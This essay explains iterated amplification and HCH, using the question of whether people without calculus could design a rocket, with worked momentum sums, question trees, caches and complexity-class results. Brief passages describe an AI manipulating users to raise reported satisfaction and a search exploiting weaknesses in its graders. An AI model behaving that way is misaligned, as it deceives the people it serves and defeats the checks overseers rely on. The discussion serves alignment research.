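# Knowledge accumulation in decomposed reasoning: could people who know no calculus design a rocket?

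## What does the rocket question ask?

Iterated amplification is a proposal for supervising AI systems on work that no single person could do or check. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, developed it in the second half of the 2010s. A person splits a hard question into smaller ones and passes those to assistants, who may split them again. The person then combines the assistants' answers, and an AI system learns to give directly the answers that this process produces slowly. The proposal assumes that hard work can be split into pieces small enough for people who know little about the whole.

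In item 2.2.5 of his 2018 FAQ about Christiano's research agenda, Alex Zhu tests that assumption on tasks that require a large build-up of knowledge. He asks how the HCH of a human who doesn't know calculus would work out how to build a rocket. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", an imaginary organisation staffed by copies of one person, each of whom can put questions to further copies. Zhu files the item under universality, the conjecture that such an organisation could eventually carry out any kind of workable reasoning.

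He thought the copies would find it difficult to design the rocket if they could only ask and answer questions, but that it would be possible if they also shared a memory. Knowledge would accumulate in the memory, and the humans would work like ants in a colony, carrying out a larger thought process that none of them holds. He added that he was still somewhat confused about the details and would like to see a fuller implementation.

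The FAQ is Zhu's interpretation of Christiano's views. Christiano asked Zhu to correct serious errors in earlier drafts. He endorsed the published version as a reasonable account of his views, though he might have put many small points differently. His endorsement covers the document as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much weight he would give the ants.

### Why put someone without calculus in charge?

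The rocket question is about people who know no calculus, even though engineers would be the obvious choice to design a rocket, because Christiano designed amplification for AI systems that know more than the people supervising them.

Such a system learns from a training signal, some measure of how well it is doing. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car is driving well. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks where neither method works, which it calls "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do these jobs or take in enough of the situation to grade an AI's attempt at them. We could wait to see how the economy turns out, but that takes years. The usual alternative is to measure something easier, such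 as how satisfied users say they are, and hope that it reflects long-term benefit to society. An AI that optimizes hard for reported satisfaction may manipulate the users.

Suppose an AI proposes a rocket engine and defends it with pages of differential equations, but the overseer, the person who must accept or reject the result, knows no calculus. She can approve the engine and see what happens, or she can refuse and give up every design whose justification she can't understand. If AI systems come to know physics that no human knows, even the best engineers will be in her position. The rocket is a useful test case because calculus and rockets already exist, so outsiders can tell whether the organisation got it right.

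### One round of amplification and distillation

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human, X for the AI system in training, and Amplify^H(X) for the human working with several copies of X. One round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and writes a subquestion that would help with it. A copy of X answers. H repeats this a fixed number of times, then writes an answer to Q, and the system records every decision H made.
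2. A second model, H′, trains on these records until it can predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. H′ can then do most of the splitting, which spares the human.
3. H′ and the copies of X answer a large batch of fresh questions together.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, and learns to go from one to the other without any splitting.

The first three steps are amplification, and the last is distillation. All four run in parallel, repeatedly. At first X answers at random and is no help to H, so X can learn only what H can answer alone. Once X has learned those simple answers, H can use them to build slightly better ones, which X then learns. If this goes well, the final X behaves roughly like an exponentially large team of copies of H.

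Each round needs to bring only a small improvement. Christiano and colleagues point out that X can still learn from ten copies working together if they do just 10% better than one copy alone. But H has to be able to split the question. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the plain-language announcement of the same work, states two assumptions, that a human shown a piece of the task can name clear smaller parts of it and that a human can do very small instances unaided. It gives the example of defending a computer network, which a person could split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways the two might interact. Someone who has run a network can write that list, but it is much less clear that someone without calculus can write one for a rocket, because some of the entries would be things she has never heard of.

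The experiments in the 2018 paper do not settle this. The researchers used five toy problems, with a hand-written algorithm standing in for the human. In one of them the context is a permutation σ of up to 64 items, a rule that sends each item to some item, and the question is where item x ends up after the rule has run k times. The algorithm splits the question by halving:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find where x is after ten applications, you can ask where it is after five, then ask where the item you get is after five more. X learned to answer for up to 63 applications after 7,000 calls to the algorithm. The five problems took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls each, whereas ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples. These results are decent evidence that distillation can work, at least on toy problems. But the researchers supplied the halving rule themselves, and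 they say the experiments do not show whether humans can split up interesting real tasks.

### HCH, with and without a shared memory

*Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit Ought, describes the general idea as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. HCH is an extreme case, with no training and no limit on the number of people.

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines HCH with a man called Hugh and a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on. If every Hugh passes his question along unchanged, nobody does any work. Vaniver, a commenter on the post, describes a version that should finish. Hugh cannot prove a conjecture but sees that he could if he had three lemmas, so he sends each lemma to a copy. The copy with the first lemma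 needs three smaller ones and sends those on, until a copy receives a lemma he can prove without help.

The two forms of HCH differ in what else the workers may do.

```
QUESTION TREE (weak HCH)

"Design a rocket that reaches orbit"            overseer
 |
 |-- "How much fuel does it need?"              worker
 |     |-- "How fast must it end up going?"     worker
 |     |-- "How does burning fuel change        worker
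 |            its speed?"
 |
 |-- "What shape should the nozzle have?"       worker

Questions go down, answers come up.


SHARED-MEMORY HCH (strong HCH)

The same people and the same questions, and any worker can also
  - message another worker, or go back to one consulted earlier
  - read and write a common store of definitions, results,
    methods and open problems
```

In the question tree, the worker on nozzles cannot see what the worker on fuel has learned. Vaniver notes that copies in different branches could prove the same lemma thousands of times. With shared memory, one worker could prove it and the rest could look it up. Zhu says that most people mean the question tree when they write "HCH", while Christiano by then meant the shared-memory form, so people arguing about HCH may be discussing different things.

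The forms are also less distinct than the diagram suggests. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* adds features one at a time, and an early one is the pointer, a label that stands for a piece of data. A worker can pass on a pointer without opening it, so even a plain question tree can handle a book or a list of a million items that no worker could read. Later features include follow-up messages to a worker already consulted and workspaces that people keep revising. Ought is wary of letting one worker's changes affect distant parts of the tree, because a worker's job is clear when he serves only the person who asked, and less clear when people he doesn't know also depend on what he writes.

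The difficulty of the rocket question depends heavily on how long each worker has, which neither diagram shows. Rafael Harth, another commenter under paulfchristiano's post, observes that HCH is a family of schemes with two settings, the human and the time each human gets to think. If every worker had five years, the puzzle would go away, because they could all study engineering. Ought's taxonomy gives each worker 15 minutes, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts the scheme, bases his argument on workers who last one day.

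The time limit was also one day per worker when a reader called cousin_it asked for the hardest problem that a limited HCH might solve, with ten levels of workers and ten queries each. paulfchristiano guessed that this was in the ballpark of "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if workers can use pointers. He added that it depends on the human, that it is hard to know, and that most people are less optimistic. General relativity needs far more mathematics than a rocket does. If everyone uses all ten queries, the tree holds about 1.1 billion workers, who together do some three million years of labour. cousin_it answered that a day is not even enough to get fluent in calculus, and asked what a typical day would look like at each level, but the thread contains no reply.

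### Four things "knowing calculus" could mean

That exchange is hard to judge partly because "knowing calculus" covers several abilities, and an organisation might have some of them without the others. Take a standard result. A rocket far from any planet throws out exhaust at speed vₑ, and its mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as the fuel burns. Its gain in speed is

Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀/m₁)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With exhaust at 3 km/s and a rocket that burns 90 of its 100 tonnes, the gain is about 6.9 km/s.

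Carrying out a procedure is the least demanding of the four. Anyone with a calculator can put numbers into this formula, and a patient worker can apply written rules for differentiation without knowing what a derivative is. The organisation looks good at this, though somebody still has to supply the procedure. Ought argues that workers who can pass on subquestions and pointers could together run any computer program, each doing one step.

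Choosing a procedure is a different ability from carrying it out. A worker calculating the rocket's final speed must notice that the rocket gets lighter as it burns fuel, so the same thrust accelerates it more and more, and must recognize that this kind of problem calls for integration. A manual of methods does not help much if nobody knows which one to use. In the permutation experiment, the hand-written algorithm made this choice every time.

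If the common store holds no calculus at all, the workers have to discover it. They would need to think of cutting a changing quantity into ever smaller pieces, and then find that the sums settle on a value. Zhu's comparison with ants helps least here, because ants follow rules that evolution gave them, while these workers would have to write their own.

The overseer most needs to be able to recognise a correct result. Suppose two workers send her different formulas, the one above and Δv = vₑ × (m₀ − m₁)/m₀. The second wrongly assumes the rocket keeps its launch mass, and gives a gain of 2.7 km/s. Both formulas look equally plausible to someone without calculus, but she could still catch the error by using plain arithmetic to add up the gain over a few hundred small burns, which is much easier than inventing the logarithm formula. Other parts of a rocket may not be as easy to check.

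So the answer to Zhu's question may be yes for one of these abilities and no for another. An organisation could be very good at carrying out calculus but very bad at discovering it. It could also discover a good deal but have no way to show the overseer that the discoveries are sound.

### What would count as a yes

The organisation has to produce a sound design, one that competent engineers would expect to fly. A convincing report about rockets is not enough.

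It also has to do so without a worker who was taught the subject beforehand. If one of the billion workers had an aerospace degree, the task would become finding that worker. Zhu did not say whether the shared memory starts out empty, so it is unclear whether workers can use books. Ought's taxonomy would probably let them query Google or Wikipedia. A calculus textbook in the shared memory would make the problem easier but not trivial. Nobody would have to discover calculus, but workers would still have to find the right chapter and tell whether they had applied it properly, in 15 minutes or a day.

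The overseer must also end up with good reason to trust the design. Ought notes that in a recursive scheme, a mistake by the person at the top makes the whole answer wrong, and so can a mistake lower down if the people using the result are careless. Accepting a correct design on a hunch does not meet this condition, since she would have accepted a faulty one on the same hunch. With a rocket, she could eventually test the engine. For the public transit system that Christiano and colleagues use as their worked example, the equivalent test takes ten years. Amplification exists for tasks like that, where her trust has to come from the work itself, before anyone builds anything.

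## How far can a tree of questions get without calculus?

The formula for a rocket's gain in speed contains a logarithm, and engineers normally derive it with calculus. People who can only add, multiply and divide can still get as close to its answer as they like. One example is a rocket that starts with a mass of 100 tonnes, burns 80 tonnes of propellant and expels the exhaust at 3,000 m/s, far enough from any planet that gravity and air don't matter.

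The workers know one piece of physics, conservation of momentum. Momentum is mass times speed, and when a body throws part of itself backwards, the rest gains exactly as much momentum forwards. The workers pretend that the propellant leaves in separate packets. Suppose a packet of 10 tonnes leaves the full rocket and the remaining 90 tonnes speeds up by 300 m/s. The packet leaves at 3,000 m/s relative to the rocket, so someone who had been coasting alongside sees it go backwards at 2,700 m/s. 90 × 300 and 10 × 2,700 are both 27,000, so the momentum balances. In general, each packet adds

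3,000 × packet mass ÷ mass of the rocket before the packet leaves

If all 80 tonnes leave as one packet, the rocket gains 2,400 m/s. Four packets of 20 tonnes add 600, 750, 1,000 and 1,500 m/s, for a total of 3,850 m/s, because each one pushes a lighter rocket than the last. Eight packets give about 4,287 m/s, eighty about 4,769 and eight hundred about 4,822. A real engine burns smoothly, and calculus gives the exact answer for a smooth burn as 3,000 × ln 5, or about 4,828 m/s, so 800 divisions get within 6 m/s of the exact answer.

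Here is a question tree that would produce that number.

```
"How much speed does the rocket gain?"                     4,822 m/s
 |
 |-- "It gets lighter as it burns. How do I                cut the fuel
 |    allow for that?"                                     into packets
 |
 |-- "How much speed does one packet add?"                 3,000 x packet
 |     |                                                   / mass before
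 |     |-- "What stays the same when a body
 |            throws part of itself away?"                 momentum
 |
 |-- "Add up 800 packets of 0.1 tonnes,                    4,822
 |    starting from 100 tonnes."
 |     |-- "Add up 100 packets, starting from 100."        316
 |     |     |-- "Add up 10 packets, starting from 100."   30
 |     |     |-- nine more like it
 |     |
 |     |-- seven more, starting from 90, 80 ... 30
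 |
 |-- "Would smaller packets change the answer much?"       by 12 m/s at most
```

The big sum takes 80 workers to do the divisions, eight to add up their answers and one to add up those eight. Ought allows each worker 15 minutes, so these 89 people do about 22 hours of work in total. None of them needs to know that the numbers describe a rocket. Ought's example splits arithmetic in the same way, where a worker who has to find 351 × 5019 asks someone else for 300 × 5019. Gaspard de Prony ran a computing office in a similar way in the 1790s.

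### What the sums take for granted

The questions near the top of the tree require all the difficult thinking, and the people doing divisions can't help with it.

Somebody has to think of cutting the burn into packets, which is a much smaller step than inventing calculus. A worker who tries one packet and then two gets 2,400 m/s and then 3,200 m/s, a strong hint that the number of packets matters and that she should try more. But she has to ask for both totals herself, because if workers on different branches each ask for only one, nobody sees that the totals differ.

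Somebody also has to know the momentum rule and apply it correctly. If the workers divide by the launch mass every time, they get 2,400 m/s no matter how many packets they use, so their totals agree even though they are about half the true value.

The workers also need a reason to believe that the totals settle towards a fixed value, and seeing them rise more and more slowly isn't enough. For an impossible rocket that is pure propellant and burns all 100 of its tonnes, the same method gives about 14,900 m/s with eighty packets, 21,800 with eight hundred and 28,700 with eight thousand. The total grows without limit, by roughly another 6,900 m/s every time the workers make the packets ten times smaller.

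For the rocket that burns 80 tonnes, a worker can rule this out with simple arithmetic. She does each sum again, but divides by the mass after the packet leaves, which gives a total that is too high. With eight packets, the low version divides by 100, 90, 80 and so on down to 30, and the high version by 90, 80, 70 and so on down to 20. The two lists share everything except the 100 and the 20, so the totals differ by

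3,000 × 10 × (1/20 − 1/100) = 1,200 m/s

The gap is proportional to the packet size, at 120 m/s per tonne. With packets of 0.1 tonnes it is 12 m/s, and the true gain must lie between 4,822 and 4,834 m/s. She can make the gap as small as she likes by using smaller packets. A calculus textbook would justify the integral in much the same way, so a worker who comes up with this argument has discovered a fair amount of calculus.

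The exhaust speed has to come from outside the tree, since somebody must measure it on an engine or work it out from other measurements. If the real speed is 10% lower than 3,000 m/s, the rocket gains about 480 m/s less than the workers expect. That shortfall is about eighty times the error from using 800 packets, and using smaller packets would not reduce it.

### Trying designs instead of differentiating

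Workers can add up packets instead of computing an integral. Engineers also use derivatives, mostly to find the best value of something, which workers can look for by trying many values.

Suppose the rocket has two stages, so that it can drop the lower stage's empty tanks and engines partway up. It has a mass of 100 tonnes at launch, including 2 tonnes of cargo, and tanks and engines make up a tenth of each stage's mass. The designer has to choose the mass of the upper part, meaning the second stage and the cargo together. An upper part that is too light holds little propellant, while one that is too heavy gains little speed from the lower stage. An engineer writes the total gain in speed as a function of this mass, sets its derivative to zero and finds that the best mass is √200 tonnes, about 14.14, which gives a total of roughly 8,889 m/s.

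Workers without calculus could first try 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90 tonnes. The 10- and 20-tonne designs tie at about 8,801 m/s, and all the heavier ones do worse. The workers could then try each whole number from 11 to 19 and find that 14 tonnes is best. That design is less than 0.1 m/s worse than the engineer's answer, a difference too small to matter in building a rocket. The packet sums are about 10 m/s too low for all the good designs, so they still rank those designs correctly.

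That takes 18 trials with two burns each. At 89 workers per burn, it needs about 3,200 workers and 800 hours of work, while an engineer can do it on one sheet of paper. An organisation with a billion workers could easily manage this. But designing a rocket means choosing many quantities, and the work grows steeply if workers try every combination. Ten quantities with ten possible values each give ten billion designs.

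The workers can search with far fewer trials if they start from one design, change each of the ten quantities slightly in turn, see which changes help, and move in that direction. Each step takes 11 trials. The workers are estimating derivatives by hand, even if no one calls them that. They may get stuck on a design that no small change improves, when a very different design would be better.

Christiano discussed searches of this kind in 2018, in the comments under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a critique by Yudkowsky. He suggested that when a problem seems to need a flash of insight, an organisation could use brute-force search instead, perhaps over ideas that people happen to propose. Another commenter objected that the workers need some way to divide up the possibilities so that they cover all of them, which is hard when the unknowns are real numbers and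 it isn't obvious which values to try. Christiano replied that they can pick at random. That would work well for the upper stage, where any value between about 13 and 15 tonnes is nearly as good as the best one, but badly for a design with fifty quantities that all have to be right at once.

Christiano was more worried about what the search might find. A large search may turn up a proposal that exploits a weakness in the people or procedures that grade it. Suppose the workers in the two-stage example can also vary the mass of the tanks, and they grade designs only on speed. The search will favour ever thinner tanks, and the winning rocket will burst on the launch pad. The organisation can use search in place of the insight, but somebody still has to write a test that bad designs can't pass.

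### The cost of deriving everything again

Workers can calculate each packet's contribution to the sum separately because a packet's place in the list tells them how heavy the rocket is. With air resistance, they can't, because drag depends on the rocket's speed and height. The worker on packet 800 has to ask for both at the end of packet 799.

Suppose he asks a single question, "How fast and how high is the rocket after packet 799?", and the worker who gets it asks the same about packet 798, and so on. This makes a manageable chain of 800 people. Now suppose he asks for the speed and the height separately. Each of the two workers who get these questions needs both the earlier speed and the earlier height, and also asks for them separately. No worker would see a mistake in what he did, but the number of questions doubles with every packet. It is 1,024 after ten packets and a number with 241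 digits after 800.

Ought uses budgets to keep trees of questions from growing out of control. Each question comes with a limit on the number of calls to workers it can use. A worker decides how much of that limit to pass on with each subquestion, and the workers below return any calls they don't use. A budget would stop the doubling, but the workers would run out of calls long before they had an answer.

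Much the same can happen with knowledge in general. Say that a result about engines rests on five simpler results, each of those rests on five simpler ones, and so on through ten levels. In a question tree where nobody can look up earlier work, the workers ask

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

questions at the bottom level alone, and about 12.2 million in total. At 15 minutes each, that is some three million hours, or 1,500 years of work for one person with a full-time job.

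Most of this work may be repetition. Suppose each level contains only five distinct results, and each one uses all five from the level below. Then there are 50 distinct results below the one about engines, so the workers need only 51 derivations if they store each one, and they could finish in under 13 hours. Without storage, they would derive each of the five bottom results almost two million times. Real subjects are less regular, but rocket design repeatedly uses a few ideas, such as pressure, momentum and energy, so it probably involves a great deal of repetition.

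The simplest remedy is a cache, which saves each answer a worker gives. If anyone asks the same question again, the system returns the saved answer, so no worker has to answer it twice. A cache is more limited than a shared memory, because the workers don't decide what goes into it and can't browse it. It also helps only when the questions match, and a simple cache would treat "How does burning fuel change its speed?" and "How much faster does it go as the fuel burns?" as different questions. Ought suggests that machine learning could recognise when two questions mean the same thing.

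Caches become more useful when combined with pointers, which workers can pass on unopened. Suppose a worker answers "How much speed does a packet of mass [A] add to a rocket of mass [B]?" without opening A or B. He has in effect done algebra, so the system can reuse his answer for all 800 packets and for every other rocket.

### Links between branches

Repetition also matters for a more basic objection to question trees, that the parts of a hard problem depend on one another. The engine's designer needs to know what the tanks weigh, because the engine has to lift them, and the tanks' designer needs to know how fast the engine burns propellant, because the tanks have to feed it. In a question tree, the two designers work on different branches and can't talk to each other.

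The commenter who raised the problem of real numbers also raised this one, using the game of Go as his example. A program can explore possible moves as a tree, with a separate worker on each branch. But if something found in one line of play should change how the program judges another, the branches need a link, and a plain tree has none. He suspected that the most interesting problems in science and engineering are mostly like this, and require somebody to keep many half-finished thoughts in mind at once.

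Christiano answered that a tree can do without the link and "just unroll the computation". When the engine designer needs to know about the tanks, he asks the whole tank question himself, which creates a second copy of the tank branch beneath him. If the parts depend on each other, the designers work in rounds, and each asks for the other parts as they stood one round earlier, back to a first rough guess.

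The unrolled tree is enormous. Suppose a rocket has ten parts, and each designer needs the previous version of the other nine. After six rounds of revision, a single engine design rests on

9⁶ = 531,441

questions about first drafts, although there are only ten first drafts.

Christiano didn't think this mattered much as long as the trained model is efficient, because nobody has to run the whole tree. The tree describes what the model is supposed to learn. Only a handful of its workers exist at any one time, and distillation replaces the rest. An inefficient tree may need more rounds of training, but he expected the speed of training to depend mostly on how quickly the underlying model can learn new things.

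This seems a good answer to the complaint about the amount of work, if distillation works as well as he hopes. A model would have to answer correctly, in one step, a question that stands for half a million others. If it gets one design in a hundred wrong, and its mistakes are independent, an engine designer who relies on the designs of nine other parts has about a 9% chance of working from at least one bad design. Careful designers would catch some of these mistakes, but each round adds new ones.

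The copies also need to agree. Many tank designs would work, and if the engine designer's copy of the tank branch produces one and the overseer's copy produces another, the engine won't fit the rocket. Identical workers given identical questions should choose the same tank, but the wording of the questions can easily differ between branches, and a trained model may not answer the same way twice.

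Christiano asked the commenter for an example of understanding that nobody could spread across many short-lived people. He said calculus, which Yudkowsky had suggested to him earlier, is not such an example. In his view, anything people can write down as formal rules is easy to distribute, and intuition mainly helps an expert get the same results faster. The packet sums fit that description well. But he was talking about knowledge already put into rules, and the people in the rocket question may have to find the rules first.

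### What the complexity results prove

Several researchers have tried to work out the theoretical limits of such schemes using complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory they take to solve. They replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. P is the class of problems such an algorithm can solve on its own. If an AI proposes answers and the algorithm only has to check them, the pair can solve the problems in NP, a class that may well be larger.

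The approach comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes that two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, each trying to win. The debaters can settle a very long calculation while showing the judge only a small part of it. Suppose Alice claims that the 800 packets add 5,000 m/s, when the true sum is 4,822. Bob asks her for the totals of the first 400 packets and the last 400. These have to add up to 5,000, so at least one is too high, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds she is defending a claim about a single packet, which might be that 0.1 tonnes of exhaust adds 6 m/s to a rocket of 60 tonnes. The judge does one division and gets 5.

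With this kind of narrowing, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example from Irving and colleagues is a physics simulation that runs for exponentially many steps, as long as the description of its state stays reasonably short and no step involves chance.

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger extended the analysis to question trees in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). In his proof, each worker receives a complete snapshot of a computation, carries out one step, and passes the new snapshot on as a question. The snapshot has to fit inside a question, which limits the computation's memory, so this method also reaches PSPACE.

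He soon found a better method, which he published in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*. Instead of passing on the snapshot, a worker who needs to know what the computation looked like at one spot after step 5,000 asks a few small questions about step 4,999, and the workers below ask about step 4,998. Each question contains only a couple of numbers, and even a step number with a hundred digits fits on one line. This lets question trees reach EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponentially many steps. With pointers, workers can pass on a snapshot of any size, because each worker opens only the part he is about to change. The trees then reach R, which contains every problem that some program can solve in a finite time.

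| Scheme | Class it reaches | What the class contains |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | PSPACE | Problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory |
| Question tree | EXP | Problems a computer can solve in exponential time |
| Question tree with pointers | R | Every problem that some program can settle |

The table gives lower bounds, so a scheme may turn out to be more powerful than its entry, but not less.

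These theorems don't settle the rocket question, because they don't apply directly to people. If they did, the answer would be yes, since a program could surely design a rocket and a question tree with pointers can carry out any program. Hubinger assumes a human who can reliably solve every problem in P, which includes adding up a trillion numbers, and a model trained until it makes no mistakes. The human also gets an instant answer to every question, however many more questions lie underneath. In his EXP proof, each step rests on several questions about the step before, as in the tree with separate questions for speed and height. To follow a program for 800 steps, a literal tree of people would need more questions than there are atoms in the universe, while a laptop runs 800 steps in less than a millionth of a second. Irving and colleagues describe their results as "analogies only", and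 they don't expect real training methods to reach all of PSPACE.

Even with perfect models and unlimited time, the theorems don't explain how people without calculus would find a method for designing rockets. A scheme reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, the human could follow some strategy that leads to correct answers. In Hubinger's proofs, the strategy is always to take a program that solves the problem and carry out one step of it. The workers start with that program, which for rockets would be a complete design method. Irving and colleagues likewise choose the judge's rule after they know what the problem is, and the judge who caught Alice already knew how much speed a packet adds.

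The complexity classes are also of very little use for judging a single question, because they describe how a problem's difficulty grows as its inputs get longer. "Design a rocket that reaches orbit" is one question with one fixed input. Some very short program prints a blueprint for a working rocket and stops, so the question is trivial by the standards of complexity theory, even though the people who need a rocket don't know which program it is.

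The theorems show that an organisation whose members each take one tiny local step can carry out a large and complicated piece of reasoning if they have the right instructions. They leave open whether the workers could write those instructions. Christiano raised a similar question in his exchange with the commenter, asking whether an organisation built from a person who had never trained for a task would still be universal.

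The workers could look for a method the way they looked for a good upper stage, by trying candidates on small problems where they can check the answers. With ten possible instructions, there are 10⁵⁰ methods 50 instructions long. Even a billion workers could test only a tiny fraction of them, so they would need a very good idea of where to look.

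## Can short-lived workers build on knowledge none of them has time to learn?

People who invent new methods have usually spent years studying older ones, but each worker in HCH has only 15 minutes or a day. Even with a complete library of mathematics, they might run out of time before reading enough to add to it.

### Inventors who live for one day

Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a bottleneck that an amplified organisation couldn't get past, and Yudkowsky answers in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. His workers are smart but start out knowing only concrete arithmetic. Each one runs for a single day, understands algebra by the end of it, and then stops for good. He asks how a system of such workers could come to invent Hessian-free optimisation.

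Hessian-free optimisation is a method for training neural networks, which learn by adjusting numbers called weights, often millions of them, to reduce their errors. Most training methods use only the slope of the error, which is how much the error changes when each weight changes a little. Hessian-free optimisation also uses the curvature, which is how those slopes change as the weights change. It does this without writing out the Hessian, the full table of curvatures, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights.

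Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation, which he knew was already out of date in 2018, because it has no simple everyday metaphor. A worker might pick up the gist of a second derivative in minutes, since anyone who has sat in an accelerating car has some feel for it. He couldn't think of a comparison that would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for someone to use it in an engineering design without a mathematical understanding of calculus. He thought that if one exists, people who don't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

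He also ruled out a second shortcut. The workers may not succeed by operating a simple computer, step by step, that runs a program much smarter than they are. That would make them human transistors, people who follow local rules correctly without understanding the larger computation. The complexity theorems already show that human transistors can run any program they are given, so Yudkowsky's question is whether the invention can happen in thoughts that the workers themselves have. (Whether such workers would keep control of the result is a separate worry of his.)

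His pessimism was mostly about short lives. He wasn't sure that people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel, but he believed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. As he understood the proposal, the workers can't live longer because the AI has to learn from a great many recorded examples, and researchers couldn't collect enough if each one took a person a month.

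Christiano replied that the obvious way to settle the question was to run the experiment, though not with Hessian-free optimisation, since inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He thought people with moderate training could probably learn to break such a task into tiny pieces without acting as human transistors, and he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about them two years later, he said he didn't think they had appeared. He reported reasonable progress on some physics problems, which he considered easier than the original challenge, but said it had been much slower than he had hoped.

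### How much of a life goes on catching up

A worker who has a lifetime of T hours and needs L hours of study to reach the edge of a subject has T − L hours left for new work. If a first course in calculus takes 150 hours, including exercises, a worker who needs only that course has T − 150 hours left.

| Worker's life | Hours in total | Hours left after the course |
|---|---|---|
| A day | 8 | None |
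| A month | 160 | 10 |
| A year | 2,000 | 1,850 |

The month-long workers do some new work, but each spends 94% of the time studying. It takes 185 of them, and 29,600 hours in total, to do as much new work as one person does in a year, and each has to hand over to a successor after ten hours of new work. The day-long workers never finish the course, so hiring more of them doesn't help. Yudkowsky's workers get stuck even earlier, because algebra takes up their whole day.

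The subject also gets longer as people add to it. Say that a newcomer needs r hours to absorb what somebody else took an hour to find out. After K hours of new work, the newcomer has to study for L + rK hours, and progress stops once that fills the whole of T, which happens at

K = (T − L)/r

If six minutes of reading can replace an hour of discovery, r is 0.1. The month-long workers then stop making progress after about 100 hours of new work, and the year-long workers after about 18,500. A larger workforce reaches the limit sooner but doesn't raise it. This model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes every worker has to learn everything.

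In the thread under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, the commenter who brought up Go described an organisation that has hit this limit. A scientist spends a week digesting everything that has happened so far, then vanishes before she can make any progress, and her replacement spends a week digesting it all again.

A different commenter, who like Zhu compared the workers to ants, thought a week per worker might be enough. He had claimed that working out how to upload a human brain to a computer would take the equivalent of at least a year of a competent scientist's reasoning. Christiano asked whether he really believed that 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, couldn't match one scientist with a year. The commenter said he didn't believe that, and even found it plausible that large teams of scientists with a week each could reproduce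 any intellectual progress humans have made.

He was more sceptical about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each. He thought ten million of them could not match a single scientist with a week, unless they became human transistors. He was worried about the time they would need to catch up on earlier work. He guessed that a scientist could absorb the distilled results of decades or even centuries of other people's reasoning in a day or two. That would leave most of a week for new work, but ten minutes would be hopelessly short. The total amount of thinking can't have been his concern, since a trillion ten-minute scientists would put in about 19 million years of it, and the 100,000 one-week scientists only about 1,900. He hadn't thought hard about exactly where the threshold lies, and said he might revise it.

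His scientists presumably know calculus already, so the day or two covers only what their own organisation has found out. The people in the rocket question would also need the 150-hour course, so even a week would be too short for them.

He compared the scientists to the alchemists in "Ars Longa, Vita Brevis", a short story by the blogger Scott Alexander about an art that takes almost a lifetime to learn. The alchemists partly overcome this by condensing what they know for the next generation, but their lifespans still severely limit what they can think. He expected the limits to be far tighter for people who had about 30 minutes to think instead of about 30 years.

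In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that if knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn before it can contribute. American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century fit that prediction. Inventors were getting their first patents later in life, specialising more narrowly and working in larger teams. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), Jones found that Nobel laureates and other famous innovators did their great work about six years later in life, on average, at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. This was because they had become less productive when young and didn't make up for it later.

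These trends could have other causes, such as changes in how universities fund research. Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis tried to isolate the effect of the burden of knowledge in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016). When the Soviet Union collapsed, a great deal of Soviet mathematics reached the West at once. This added much more to learn in fields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong than in other fields. Teams then grew more in those fields, as Jones's argument implies.

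So even people with forty-year careers seem to be limited by T − L. Science continues anyway, largely because no scientist tries to learn all of it any more.

### Textbooks, specialists and an index

A better textbook lowers both L and r. If a textbook teaches calculus in 75 hours instead of 150, the month-long workers have 85 hours left instead of 10. For the day-long workers, the 150-hour course would have to be almost 19 times shorter just to fit into their lives.

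Somebody also has to write the textbook, and that person has no more time than the readers. Yudkowsky adds that workers who can exchange only text, without illustrations, will be worse at producing textbooks that someone can read in a day. In one of the simplest schemes that Ought describes, each worker leaves notes for a successor, but reading and writing the notes both have to fit into the 15 minutes. If each takes five minutes, five are left for thinking, and the notes can never be longer than a person can read in five minutes. A long line of workers could improve such notes a great deal, but they couldn't fit a calculus course into them.

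The workers could instead specialise. If the course divides into 50 topics of three hours each, a worker with an eight-hour day can learn one topic and have five hours left to use it. But the topics build on one another. Someone can learn the chain rule, which gives the rate of change of a function applied to the output of another, in three hours only if they already know what a rate of change is. A specialist therefore has to take the earlier topics on trust and send questions about them to other specialists. Engineers routinely rely on knowledge they haven't learned, too. Few who use a calculator's sine key could explain how it computes the answer.

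Jones's inventors responded to the burden of knowledge in the same way, by narrowing their fields and relying on colleagues. But they still trained for years and shared most of their basic education with those colleagues. Specialists who have studied for three hours and have nothing else in common are a much more extreme case.

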